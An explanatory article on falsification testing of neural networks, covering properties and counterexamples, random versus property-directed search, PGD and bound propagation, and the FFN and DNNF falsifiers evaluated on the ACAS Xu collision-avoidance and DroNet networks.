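# Falsification testing of neural networks with property-directed search

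## Properties, counterexamples and two ways to check a network

Falsification testing is a method for finding faults in neural networks. A tester first writes down a property, which consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for all of them. The tester then runs the network on inputs from that set, looking for one whose output breaks the condition. Such an input is called a counterexample, or violation. A property-directed search also uses the property to choose which input to try next, instead of choosing at random.

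Engineers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. A network with high test accuracy can still produce a terrible output on an input that nobody collected. This hardly matters for a film recommender, but if a network steers a drone or advises a pilot, it matters whether any input in the operating range leads to a dangerous command. Formal verification tries to settle that question by mathematical proof, which often takes a lot of computing time. A falsifier only searches for a counterexample, which is often much faster when one exists.

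### What a property looks like

A feed-forward network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone with a copy of the network can run f on any input.

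Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, write a property as a box D, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the n inputs, and a condition φ on the outputs. The condition is made of comparisons, such as "output 1 is at most 1500" or "output 1 is below output 3", joined by "and" and "or". The property holds if φ is true of the network's output f(x) for every x in D. A counterexample is an x in D for which φ is false. Many authors call D the pre-condition and φ the post-condition.

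*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy network in which a single input refutes a property. The network has two inputs and one output, and the property is that the output is at least 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0), the two hidden units compute the sums 5 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is −5. Both inputs are within the allowed range and the output is below 0, so the property is violated.

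Realistic properties fall into a few families, which *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) illustrates with examples from vehicles and drones. A safety property limits the network's output values. For example, if a network sets the speed of a car, its designers may require that no sensor reading makes it command a speed faster than the car can physically go.

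Local robustness is a property of classifiers. Suppose a network correctly labels an image as a stop sign, and let D contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. The network is locally robust around that image if "stop sign" keeps the highest score for every image in D. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this the most widely studied property, and many of the field's methods were developed around it.

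An equivalence property compares two networks. For example, an engineer who compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer bits may want to know that the compressed copy still gives the same output as the original on every input. Such a property does not directly fit the single-function definition. The usual workaround is to merge both networks into one that receives the input once and returns both sets of outputs, so that φ can compare them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is no longer the one anyone deploys. The new version of VNN-LIB, the standard language in which verification tools read properties, therefore lets a property refer to several networks.

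### Searching for a violation and proving there is none

A single counterexample proves that a property is violated, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving that the property holds means showing that it holds at every point of D. If D contains infinitely many points, no list of successful runs can show this, so the proof needs an argument that covers all the points together.

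Falsification and verification both address whether D contains a counterexample. Verification tools answer this question directly, which makes their output slightly confusing. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated, while "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) define an algorithm as sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. It is complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time.

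A falsifier is almost automatically sound, because it finds a counterexample by running the network, and that run is evidence that the property fails. An ordinary falsifier cannot be complete on a continuous box, because when it finds no counterexample, the property may hold or the search may have missed one. Das and Mohalik state that a failed search by their own tool does not guarantee safety.

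For a verifier, the weight falls on the other verdict. A sound verifier never reports "holds" for a property that has a counterexample, and this depends on every step of its mathematics being right. Completeness costs time. Deciding such properties is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, and the complete methods in use can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some verifiers therefore settle for being sound and incomplete, and return "unknown" when their approximations are too coarse. (Usage varies. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, reserve "sound" for the correctness of "holds" and count a false "violated" as a failure of completeness.)

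Many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses arithmetic with limited precision. As Roy and colleagues point out, a proof about the first function is not strictly a proof about the second. A falsifier that runs the deployed file avoids most of this trouble, although borderline cases remain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the field's annual contest handle them. When tools disagree, the burden of proof lies with the tool that reported a violation. The organisers rerun its counterexample in one fixed software environment, and the input must lie inside D with no allowance for rounding. Even so, an output extremely close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another.

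### Trying every input, or trying some at random

The obvious way to get certainty from testing alone is to run the network on every combination of input values. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the field's standard benchmark, have five inputs. With 100 values for each input, there are 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, combinations. At 10,000 runs a second, testing them all takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

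A faster program helps only when the network has few inputs. Small networks can run one or two million times a second on a single processor core, which cuts the job to between one and three hours. But each additional input multiplies the work by 100, so a network with ten inputs would take about three million years at a million runs a second. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions even if each pixel can only be black or white.

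Even testing every grid point would not prove that the property holds. The inputs are continuous, so a region of violations narrower than the grid spacing can lie entirely between the tested values. Ruling this out would require a limit on how fast the output can change between grid points, and establishing that limit already involves some verification.

One way around this is to change the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a rounding step in front of a collision-avoidance network, which moves every sensor reading to the nearest point of a fixed grid. The network then only receives grid points, so testing all of them covers every possible input. The grid has 860,672 points, and running all of them took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one. Checking one property that covered only 60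 of the points took 0.002 seconds, while the verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds on the larger network without rounding.

The result is exact and unaffected by precision errors, but it applies only to the rounded network, which gives the same output for all readings within a grid cell. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable for collision avoidance because the original controller was a lookup table. Exhaustive testing is feasible here because the network has only five inputs and the grid is coarse, with just four values for each aircraft's speed, but it remains infeasible for most networks.

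Random testing samples D instead of covering it, and its chance of finding a counterexample is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction p of D violates the property, and the tester draws inputs uniformly and independently. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so N draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Finding the first counterexample takes 1/p draws on average. These formulas don't depend on the number of inputs to the network, so random testing works as well in a large input space as in a small one, as long as p stays reasonably big.

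If p is 1/1,000, finding a violation takes 1,000 draws on average, or a tenth of a second at 10,000 runs a second. The chance of having missed every violation is about 5% after 3,000 draws and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 draws. If p is 1/10,000,000, the chance of missing every violation in 10,000 draws is 99.9%. Finding one takes ten million draws on average, or about 17 minutes, and a 95% chance of finding one takes 30 million draws, or 50 minutes. That may still be tolerable for a small network, but if each run requires a one-second flight simulation, ten million runs take 116 days.

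The same formula also bounds p when a random search finds no violation. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, so after N draws without a violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For a million draws, that puts the violating share of D below about three in a million. More draws lower the bound but never bring it to zero. The violating share of D also differs from the probability of failure in use, since real inputs are rarely spread evenly over D.

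Marzari and colleagues estimated p, which they call the "violation rate", for one property on five of the ACAS Xu networks. Their 99% confidence intervals range from 0.45% to 5.22%. Random testing on those networks should therefore need between about 20 and 220 draws on average, which take a few hundredths of a second at most. This makes it hard to demonstrate the value of a clever search on this benchmark. A directed falsifier can beat a verifier by a wide margin on such a problem, but most of the margin may come from the speed of sampling, with direction adding almost nothing. Only a comparison with random testing can separate the two effects.

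### Using the property as a guide

Violations are not always so common. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare, and recommend a function that measures how close each test came to failure. Random testing does not use this information. If an output must stay below 15, runs that give 14.9 and 2 both count as passes, although searching near the input that gave 14.9 looks much more promising.

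A property-directed search turns the condition into a score g(x) that is negative when the output violates the condition and zero or positive when it meets it. Boetius and colleagues call this a satisfaction function. For "the output is at most c", the score is c minus the output. If two conditions must both be true, the score is the smaller of their scores; if either is enough, it is the larger. For local robustness, the score is the value for the correct class minus the highest value among the other classes. The search then tries to falsify the property by changing x within D to reduce g(x), and stops as soon as g(x) drops below zero.

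A simplified example shows how much this can save. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which may change by at most ε up or down, and the robustness score equals 100ε plus the sum of all the changes. In a random draw the ups and downs mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only about 16ε. A violation requires a sum below −100ε, which is more than six standard deviations from the average and occurs in fewer than one draw in a billion. A search that uses only the direction in which each pixel lowers the score can easily construct a counterexample by lowering every pixel by ε, which brings the score to −684ε.

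The gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input, gives that direction for a network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows it in many small steps because the slopes of a real network change from point to point. The search starts at some point in D and computes the gradient there. It then moves every input up or down by a fixed step α, whichever brings the network closer to a violation. If this pushes an input beyond its limit in D, the projection step sets it back to the limit. The program runs the network at the new point, checks the condition and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the rule as xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇L)), where L is a loss that increases as the classifier gets closer to an error, sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and Π is the projection. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single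 large step of the same kind. PGD can get stuck at a point where every small move raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere in D. Testers usually restart it from several random points, which makes finding a violation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Bound propagation takes the lower and upper limits of each input and calculates, layer by layer, limits that the values inside the network cannot exceed for any input in D. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The highest possible value uses the opposite limits. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. The final result is an interval [ℓ, u] that contains the score of every point in D. If ℓ is zero or more, a single pass has proved the property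 for all of the infinitely many points in D. If u is negative, every point in D is a counterexample. If ℓ is negative and u is zero or more, the result is inconclusive.

That undecided case is common because simple intervals don't record how values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The x₂ cancels, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds each intermediate result between −2 and 2, but it treats the two as independent and so bounds the output between −4 and 4. More careful methods, such as CROWN, express each limit as a linear formula in the original inputs. They give the exact range here but require more computation.

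Suppose the property is that this output never exceeds 3, and the score is 3 minus the output. The output never exceeds 2, so PGD will lower the score to 1 and no further, and it finds no counterexample. Simple interval arithmetic guarantees only that the score is at least −1, so it fails to prove the property even though the property holds. If we split the range of x₂ in half at zero, interval arithmetic limits the output to at most 3 on each half, and the two proofs together cover all of D. Branch and bound, the method behind many complete verifiers, repeats such splits until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

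## FFN: sampling for violations in collision-avoidance networks

FFN ("fast falsification of neural network") searches for violations without using gradients or bounds. It only runs the network, and uses the results to narrow the region from which it draws the next inputs. Das, Mohalik, Ray and Banerjee published the tool in 2021 as a quick alternative to formal verification. In their tests on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it found a counterexample for every instance (one property on one network) that a verifier had found unsafe, often in a few hundredths of a second.

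This evidence for property-directed search is probably weaker than it looks. The paper also lists how many inputs FFN tried on each instance, and later work has measured how common the violations are. Together, these figures suggest that directing the search helped little on the easy instances and slowed it down on many of the others.

### The networks and their properties

ACAS Xu advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each of its networks takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest.

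The right advice also depends on the previous advisory and on the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The designers picked five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Network 2_9, for example, covers the case where the last advisory was "weak left" and vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

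Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote the ten properties for *Reluplex* (2017) to test the verifier of that name. Property 2 covers a distant, slow intruder that is at least 55,948 feet away (more than ten miles) and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the drone flies at 1,145 or more. In that situation, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which would rate carrying on as the worst action.

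Property 3 describes the opposite kind of encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying towards each other at more than 950 feet per second. In this case "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score, so the network has to recommend a turn.

Katz and colleagues intended some properties for only some of the networks. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was not "clear of conflict". Properties 3 and 4 apply to all networks except 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, where vertical separation will last at least another minute. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network.

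### Choosing one output to push

Before drawing any samples, FFN turns the condition into an optimisation problem whose only target is the first output in the formula. FFN tries to maximise this output if the formula requires it to stay below some value, and to minimise it if it must stay above some value. Property 1 requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500, so FFN maximises that score. It maximises the same score for property 2 and minimises it for property 3.

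Searching for a high "clear of conflict" score works for property 1, which is violated exactly when that score exceeds 1,500. Property 2 is violated when "clear of conflict" scores higher than all four other outputs, so a high score alone can lead the search to the wrong inputs. Suppose one input gives "clear of conflict" a score of 20 and "strong left" 25, while another gives "clear of conflict" 10 and the highest of the other four 9. Only the second input is a counterexample, but FFN would rank the first one higher and search around it. Minimizing the highest of the other outputs minus "clear of conflict" would rank the two correctly, with 5 for the first input and −1 for the second.

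Property 7 has a similar problem. The property is violated if either strong turn gets the lowest score, but FFN's search only lowers the score for "strong right". An input that nearly gives "strong left" the lowest score therefore doesn't count as progress.

FFN evaluates the whole condition on every input it draws, so a poor target misdirects the search but never produces a false counterexample.

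### Drawing points and cutting the box

The search adapts RACOS (randomized coordinate shrinking), a general method for minimising functions whose gradients are unavailable, which Yu, Qian and Hu (2016) introduced in *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*. RACOS labels the best points so far as good and the rest as bad, finds a box that contains a good point and no bad ones, and draws most of its next points from that box.

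In each round, FFN draws 30 points per network input, or 150 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. If one of them breaks the property, the search ends. Otherwise FFN sorts the points by the target output and keeps the best few as positive examples. It then picks one positive point and one input at random, and compares that point with every negative point along that input. If the positive point's value is larger, FFN raises the lower limit of the box to a random value between the two. If it is smaller, FFN lowers the upper limit in the same way. The next round draws from the smaller box.

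A search ends when FFN finds a counterexample, the range of every input shrinks below 10⁻⁶, or 60 seconds run out. Das and colleagues also describe the tool restarting with a different random seed if it has found nothing and still has time.

Because FFN only needs to run the network, it works with any activation function. (SobolBox, a later falsifier with roots in Ray's group, also treats the network as a black box.)

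### A toy problem, and how a cut can go wrong

Das and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with two inputs and one output. The property is that the output stays below 15 when x₁ is between 4 and 6 and x₂ is between 1 and 5, so FFN tries to maximise the output. To keep the example short, they draw three points per round and keep one. The points (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4) give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. None violates the property, and (6, 4) has the highest output.

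FFN then happens to pick x₁ for the cut. The best point has a larger x₁ than (4, 2), so the lower limit rises to a random value between 4 and 6, which Das and colleagues take to be 5. The comparison with (5, 4) raises the limit again, to 6 in their example. FFN now samples from the line x₁ = 6 and draws (6, 5), which gives 16 and violates the property.

All four outputs fit f = x₁ + 2x₂, a formula inferred from these values. Under this formula, the violations form a triangle in one corner of the original box, with an area of 1/4 out of 8, or 1/32 of the box. They fill 1/16 of the box when x₁ is cut to [5, 6], and 1/8 of the line x₁ = 6. Random sampling therefore needs 32 draws on average to find a violation in the original box, but only eight after the two cuts. The second cut was lucky, because a random value between 5 and 6 will almost never be exactly 6. A cut at 5.5 would have left violations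 in 3/32 of the remaining box, still three times the original share.

A small change to the example shows how a cut can remove every violation. If the third point were (5, 4.2) instead of (5, 4), its output would be 13.4, and (6, 4) would still be the best point. FFN is as likely to cut along x₂ as x₁. If it picks x₂, it lowers the upper limit on x₂ to somewhere between 4 and 4.2, because the best point has the smaller x₂. The largest output left in the box is then at most 6 + 2 × 4.2 = 14.4, so no violations remain. Reaching a violation from the best point required a higher x₂, but FFN cut off the higher values because a worse point lay there.

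FFN is especially likely to lose narrow violations. Suppose a network with a single input between 0 and 1 violates its property only in a strip of width 0.001, and its output outside the strip is highest somewhere away from it. FFN draws 30 points in its first round, and the chance that at least one hits the strip is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Otherwise, FFN narrows the interval around the best point to exclude all the others, which leaves a few percent of the original interval. Unless the strip lies right next to the best point, FFN can't find it until the tool restarts. Random testing would need 1,000 draws on average to hit the strip, but it would never exclude the strip from the search.

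RACOS has two safeguards against this. As Yu and colleagues describe it, RACOS learns a new box each round, starting from the full domain, so a bad cut lasts only one round. It also draws 5% of its points from the full domain. FFN, as Das and colleagues present it, has neither safeguard, and its box can only shrink within a search.

RACOS draws each sample from the full domain with probability 5% and otherwise from the current box. If p is the share of the full domain that violates the property and q is the share of the box that does, each sample finds a violation with probability 0.05p + 0.95q. If the cuts have made violations ten times as common in the box, this is about 9.6p, so the search is nearly ten times as fast as random testing. If the cuts have removed all violations from the box, q is zero and the probability falls to 0.05p. The search is then 20 times slower than random testing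 but can still succeed. In FFN the probability is q, so when q is zero the search cannot find a violation until it restarts.

Yu and colleagues note that a method of this kind does not always beat uniform random search, but they prove that it is efficient for functions that satisfy L₂‖x − x*‖^β₂ ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ L₁‖x − x*‖^β₁ for some positive constants, where x* is the best point. Roughly, points close to the best one must have good values, and points far from it must have clearly worse ones. With a suitable way of learning the box, the number of draws then grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The toy network meets the condition on f, but the narrow strip does so only with extreme constants, if at all, because the values nearby don't indicate where it is.

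Shrinking the search region more aggressively can also help. In *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Han et al. add a random shrinking step to a later version of RACOS and prove that it accelerates the search. Whether shrinking helps depends on whether the values outside the violating region guide the search towards it, which nobody knows in advance for a trained network.

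### What the tests found

Das and colleagues ran FFN 100 times per instance on an ordinary laptop processor and compared it with two verifiers, nnenum and Neurify. The first follows the set of allowed inputs through the network and splits that set whenever a ReLU could be either on or off. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) describe Neurify in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*.

Neurify also does some directed searching. It computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and uses a solver to look for an input that would violate the property within those bounds. Because the bounds are loose, the input may not be a real violation, so Neurify runs the network on it to check. If it is not, Neurify looks for a ReLU whose loose bounds strongly affect the output, treats its on and off states as two cases, and tries again.

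FFN found a violation on every instance that nnenum reported as unsafe. These instances were property 2 on 43 networks, properties 3 and 4 on three networks each, property 7 on network 1_9 and property 8 on network 2_9. On property 1, nnenum proved all 45 networks safe, and FFN found no violations before it timed out.

The paper gives average times only for the 43 instances on which FFN succeeded in more than 90% of its runs, a selection that favours FFN. FFN succeeded in every run on 42 of them and in 96 out of 100 on the other. Property 7 is not among the 43, so FFN must have failed on it in at least a tenth of its runs. The table shows average times in seconds for some of these instances.

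| Property and network | Inputs FFN tried | FFN | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 on 2_7 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 on 2_6 | 148 | 0.04 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 2 on 3_4 | 874 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 on 4_1 | 986 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 2 on 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 2 on 3_2 | 18,921 | 5 | 13 | timeout |
| 8 on 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 2 on 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
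| 2 on 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 | 33 |

FFN was usually the fastest of the three tools, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. nnenum was faster than FFN on property 2 for network 1_2 and property 8 for network 2_9, and tied with it on a third instance. Neurify was faster than FFN on property 2 for networks 3_4 and 4_1. FFN took 4.5 hours on average to run all ten properties on all 45 networks (450 instances), compared with the 7.5 hours it would have taken if every instance had used its full minute.

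The top row of the table shows that a large speed-up can mean little. FFN found violations of properties 3 and 4 on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 after trying one input on average. Practically any allowed input violates the properties on these networks, so no search took place. FFN was still about 100 times faster than nnenum on these six instances, because running a small network once takes less time than starting to analyze it.

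Katz and colleagues had excluded these same three networks from the two properties. They do not explain why, but it is probably because "clear of conflict" is sensible advice when the other aircraft will stay well above or below for at least another minute.

The figure of 43 unsafe networks for property 2 is hard to reconcile with other work. The paper's list of reliably solved instances has 43 rows, but only 36 are for this property, so the figure may be the total row count reported by mistake. The counterexamples in those 36 rows show that at least 36 networks are unsafe. Marzari and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the property holds on networks 3_3 and 4_2, which leaves at most 43 unsafe networks. The figure is therefore right only if property 2 fails on every other network, including all nine whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". FFN reliably found violations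 on three of those nine.

The other published counts also conflict with these results. Katz and colleagues report violations on 35 of their 36 networks, but those 36 include both networks that α,β-CROWN proved safe. Marzari and colleagues report violations on 34 of 45 networks, but FFN found counterexamples for more than 34.

### How much direction contributed

Das and colleagues compare FFN with verifiers but not with random testing, though their sample counts allow a partial comparison. FFN draws 150 points at random before it makes any cuts. On 25 of the 43 instances, it needed fewer than 150 points on average, and most of those runs ended before the property influenced where FFN searched. For example, if random draws take 100 attempts on average to find a violation, 78% of runs succeed within the first 150.

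Another seven instances took between 150 and 300 points. The cuts can make much difference only in the remaining eleven, which took 318 to 69,740 points on average.

For most of the networks, we can estimate how many random samples it would have taken to find a violation from the share of the input box that violates the property. Marzari and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals for this share on 34 networks for property 2. Boetius and colleagues list exact values for three of these networks. An earlier counting tool had taken between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute each value. The first three rows below use the exact values, and the others use the intervals.

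| Network | Violating share | Random draws expected | Inputs FFN tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5_8 | 2.20% | 45 | 48 |
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 70 | 122 |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 667 | 2,650 |
| 5_2 | 0.86–3.58% | 28–116 | 253 |
| 2_1 | 0.45–5.01% | 20–222 | 318 |
| 4_1 | 0.33–3.04% | 33–303 | 986 |
| 2_9 | 0.18–2.77% | 36–556 | 2,012 |
| 3_7 | 0.14–2.64% | 38–714 | 3,075 |

On network 5_8, FFN performed almost exactly like random testing, as expected when nearly every run ends in the first round. On network 4_9, where violations are rarer, it needed four times as many draws as random testing would have. The first 150 draws find a violation there only about 20% of the time, so most runs went on to use the cuts, which seem to have hindered the search more than they helped.

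The same pattern holds across the benchmark. On 25 of the 32 networks that have both an FFN average and a lower limit above zero, FFN tried more inputs on average than random testing should need, even at the lowest share in the interval. On the other seven, its average is within the expected range. The 25 include all 13 networks where FFN averaged more than 150 inputs.

This calculation combines results from two separate sets of experiments, which did not compare the two methods side by side. It assumes that FFN draws uniformly from the same box in which Marzari and colleagues measured the shares. An average over 100 runs typically misses the true value by about 10%, so chance could explain a few of the closest cases but not a factor of three or four.

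The likely cause is how much each cut removes. With 150 points scattered along one input, FFN removes about 99% of that input's range in one round by keeping only the gap around a single good point. If that point is in the wrong place, the rest of the search is wasted until FFN restarts.

The cuts may have helped on the remaining five instances: property 2 on networks 1_2, 1_4, 1_6 and 3_2, and property 8 on network 2_9. FFN needed between about 11,000 and 70,000 inputs for each. There is no useful estimate of the share of inputs that violate the property in these instances, so random testing might have needed five thousand draws or a million.

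A simple experiment would be to test random inputs with faster code. FFN ran the network only about 4,000 times a second, but efficient code can run it a million times a second. At that speed, a random tester could try 60 million inputs within FFN's one-minute limit. It would have a 95% chance of finding a violation even if violations filled only one part in 20 million of the input box.

### The speed comparison as history

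In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find violations of property 2 on 35 networks, which took 82,419 seconds, or about 39 minutes per network. In 2021, FFN took a few hundredths of a second on most of the same networks. Reluplex had also run out of time on property 7, for which FFN and nnenum both found a counterexample.

Verifiers were getting faster at the same time. Wang and colleagues found Neurify to be 5,000 times faster than Reluplex on average, only a year after Reluplex came out. Neither Neurify nor nnenum fairly represents today's tools. Boetius and colleagues name α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou as the leading verifiers in the competitions of 2023 and 2024. FFN's advantage over the two other tools therefore shows only how it compared with the tools of that period, on networks where a random input is often enough to find a violation.

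Most of the violations FFN found were also harmless. Katz and colleagues report that violating property 2 later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Of the 43 instances with published times, 36 concern property 2, and six more test properties 3 and 4 on networks that those properties were never meant to cover.

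The remaining case is property 8 on network 2_9, which requires the network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The violation was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table it replaced. It had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network to remove it. Reluplex took more than 11 hours to find a counterexample, FFN took five seconds, and the verifier nnenum took a tenth of a second.

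## DNNF: turning any property into a target for adversarial attacks

FFN picks one output of a network and tries to raise or lower it, even when the property depends on several outputs. DNNF ("deep neural network falsifier") builds the whole property into the search target by adding layers to the network that measure how far the outputs are from a violation. It then runs ordinary adversarial attacks on the extended network. Shriver and colleagues published the tool in 2021.

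An adversarial attack is a program that looks for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Many attacks, including PGD, follow the gradient, so they work even on networks with hundreds of thousands of units. But they only look for violations of robustness. They can't use a rule such as "if a collision is unlikely, the drone must not steer sharply", because the rule doesn't require any group of inputs to share a class. Shriver and colleagues rewrote the rule so that existing attacks could look for violations of it without being modified.

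### Rewriting a rule about a drone

The paper's example is DroNet, a network that steers a four-rotor drone. Its input is a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, or 40,000 numbers between 0 and 1. It returns a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property requires S to be between −5 and 5 degrees whenever P is at most 0.1.

DNNF first negates the property, which gives a description of its counterexamples: P is at most 0.1, and S is below −5 or above 5. It then puts this description into disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which contains only conditions joined by "and". Here there are two alternatives:

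- P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5
- P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5

An image that fits either line is a counterexample. DNNF turns each line into a separate search problem. If negative angles mean left, one search is for sharp left turns and the other is for sharp right turns.

Next, DNNF writes each alternative as a set of linear constraints Ay ≤ b, where y lists the network's outputs. Each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and b holds the limits. For the left-turn problem, with y = (S, P), the rows of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and b is (−5, 0.1). A "greater than" condition needs its signs reversed first, so S > 5 becomes −S < −5.

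DNNF then adds two layers after the network, called the suffix. The first has one ReLU unit per constraint and computes ReLU(Ay − b). In the left-turn problem, its units are

h₁ = ReLU(S + 5) and h₂ = ReLU(P − 0.1).

The unit h₁ computes max(0, S + 5), and h₂ computes max(0, P − 0.1). Each unit is zero if the output meets its constraint, and otherwise equals the amount by which the output misses it. The last layer has two outputs, where output 0 is h₁ + h₂ and output 1 is always zero.

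| S | P | h₁ | h₂ | Output 0 | Result in the left-turn problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | no violation |
| −8 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no violation |
| −8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | violation |
| 8 | 0.05 | 13 | 0 | 13 | no violation |

In the last row, the drone turns sharply right when the risk of a collision is low, which breaks the original rule. The right-turn problem covers this violation because its first unit computes ReLU(5 − S), which is zero when S is 8.

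DNNF also adds a layer, called the prefix, in front of the network so that every search takes place in the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1. If an input of the original network ranges from ℓ to u, the prefix receives a number z between 0 and 1 and passes on ℓ + (u − ℓ)z. For a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, that is 1,500 + 300z. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so its prefix leaves them unchanged.

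The attack now targets a two-class classifier, and the only requirement is that output 0 is greater than output 1 everywhere in the unit cube. This is a local robustness property, because the unit cube consists of all points that differ from its centre by at most 0.5 in each coordinate. The "correct" class is class 0, which means "no violation".

### Why the new violation is a violation of the old rule

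Suppose an attack finds a point z where output 0 is not greater than output 1. Output 1 is always zero, and output 0 is a sum of ReLU units, which cannot be negative, so every unit must be zero. The network's outputs therefore meet every constraint in that alternative, which is one of the descriptions of a counterexample. The prefix turns z into an input inside the allowed box, and that input is the counterexample to report.

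Conversely, any counterexample to the original property gives a counterexample to at least one rewritten property. The prefix reaches every point of the box, and the counterexample fits at least one alternative, so it makes all the units in that alternative's problem zero. The original property therefore holds exactly when all the rewritten ones hold. A verifier can also use the rewritten problems if it proves every one of them.

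Output 0 can never fall below output 1, so every violation is a tie. A tool that only counts a violation when output 1 is strictly higher would miss all of them. Shriver and colleagues therefore gave TensorFuzz, one of the tools in their experiment, an explicit test for whether output 0 is less than or equal to output 1.

Strict inequalities need an extra step. The drone may steer at exactly −5 degrees, but ReLU(S + 5) is zero there, just as it is at −6. DNNF therefore replaces −5 with the largest number below −5 that the computer can store, which is about −5.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. No stored value lies between the two, so "less than −5" and "at most −5.0000005" include the same stored angles. This would not work for real numbers, because there is no largest real number below −5. As Shriver and colleagues acknowledge, their proof that the old and new problems are equivalent depends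 on finite precision.

The replacement can fail when a property compares two outputs, because the limit is then zero and the largest 32-bit floating-point number below zero is about −1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Some processors treat numbers that small as zero, which would make a permitted tie between the outputs look like a violation. Running the original network on the input and checking the original condition catches this error.

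### What the attack can follow

The suffix gives an attack a gradient to follow whenever at least one constraint is unmet. With S = −2 and P = 0.3, both units in the left-turn problem are positive, so the gradient of their sum reflects each pixel's effect on both the steering angle and the collision probability. A score equal to the larger of the two shortfalls would not depend on the probability at this point, because the steering shortfall is 3 and the probability shortfall is only 0.2.

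This also fixes FFN's problem with property 2 of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. FFN uses only the "clear of conflict" score, so it can rank a harmless input above a real counterexample. DNNF's suffix compares that score with the scores of all four other advisories. Output 0 is zero for a counterexample and positive for every other input, so a counterexample always ranks first.

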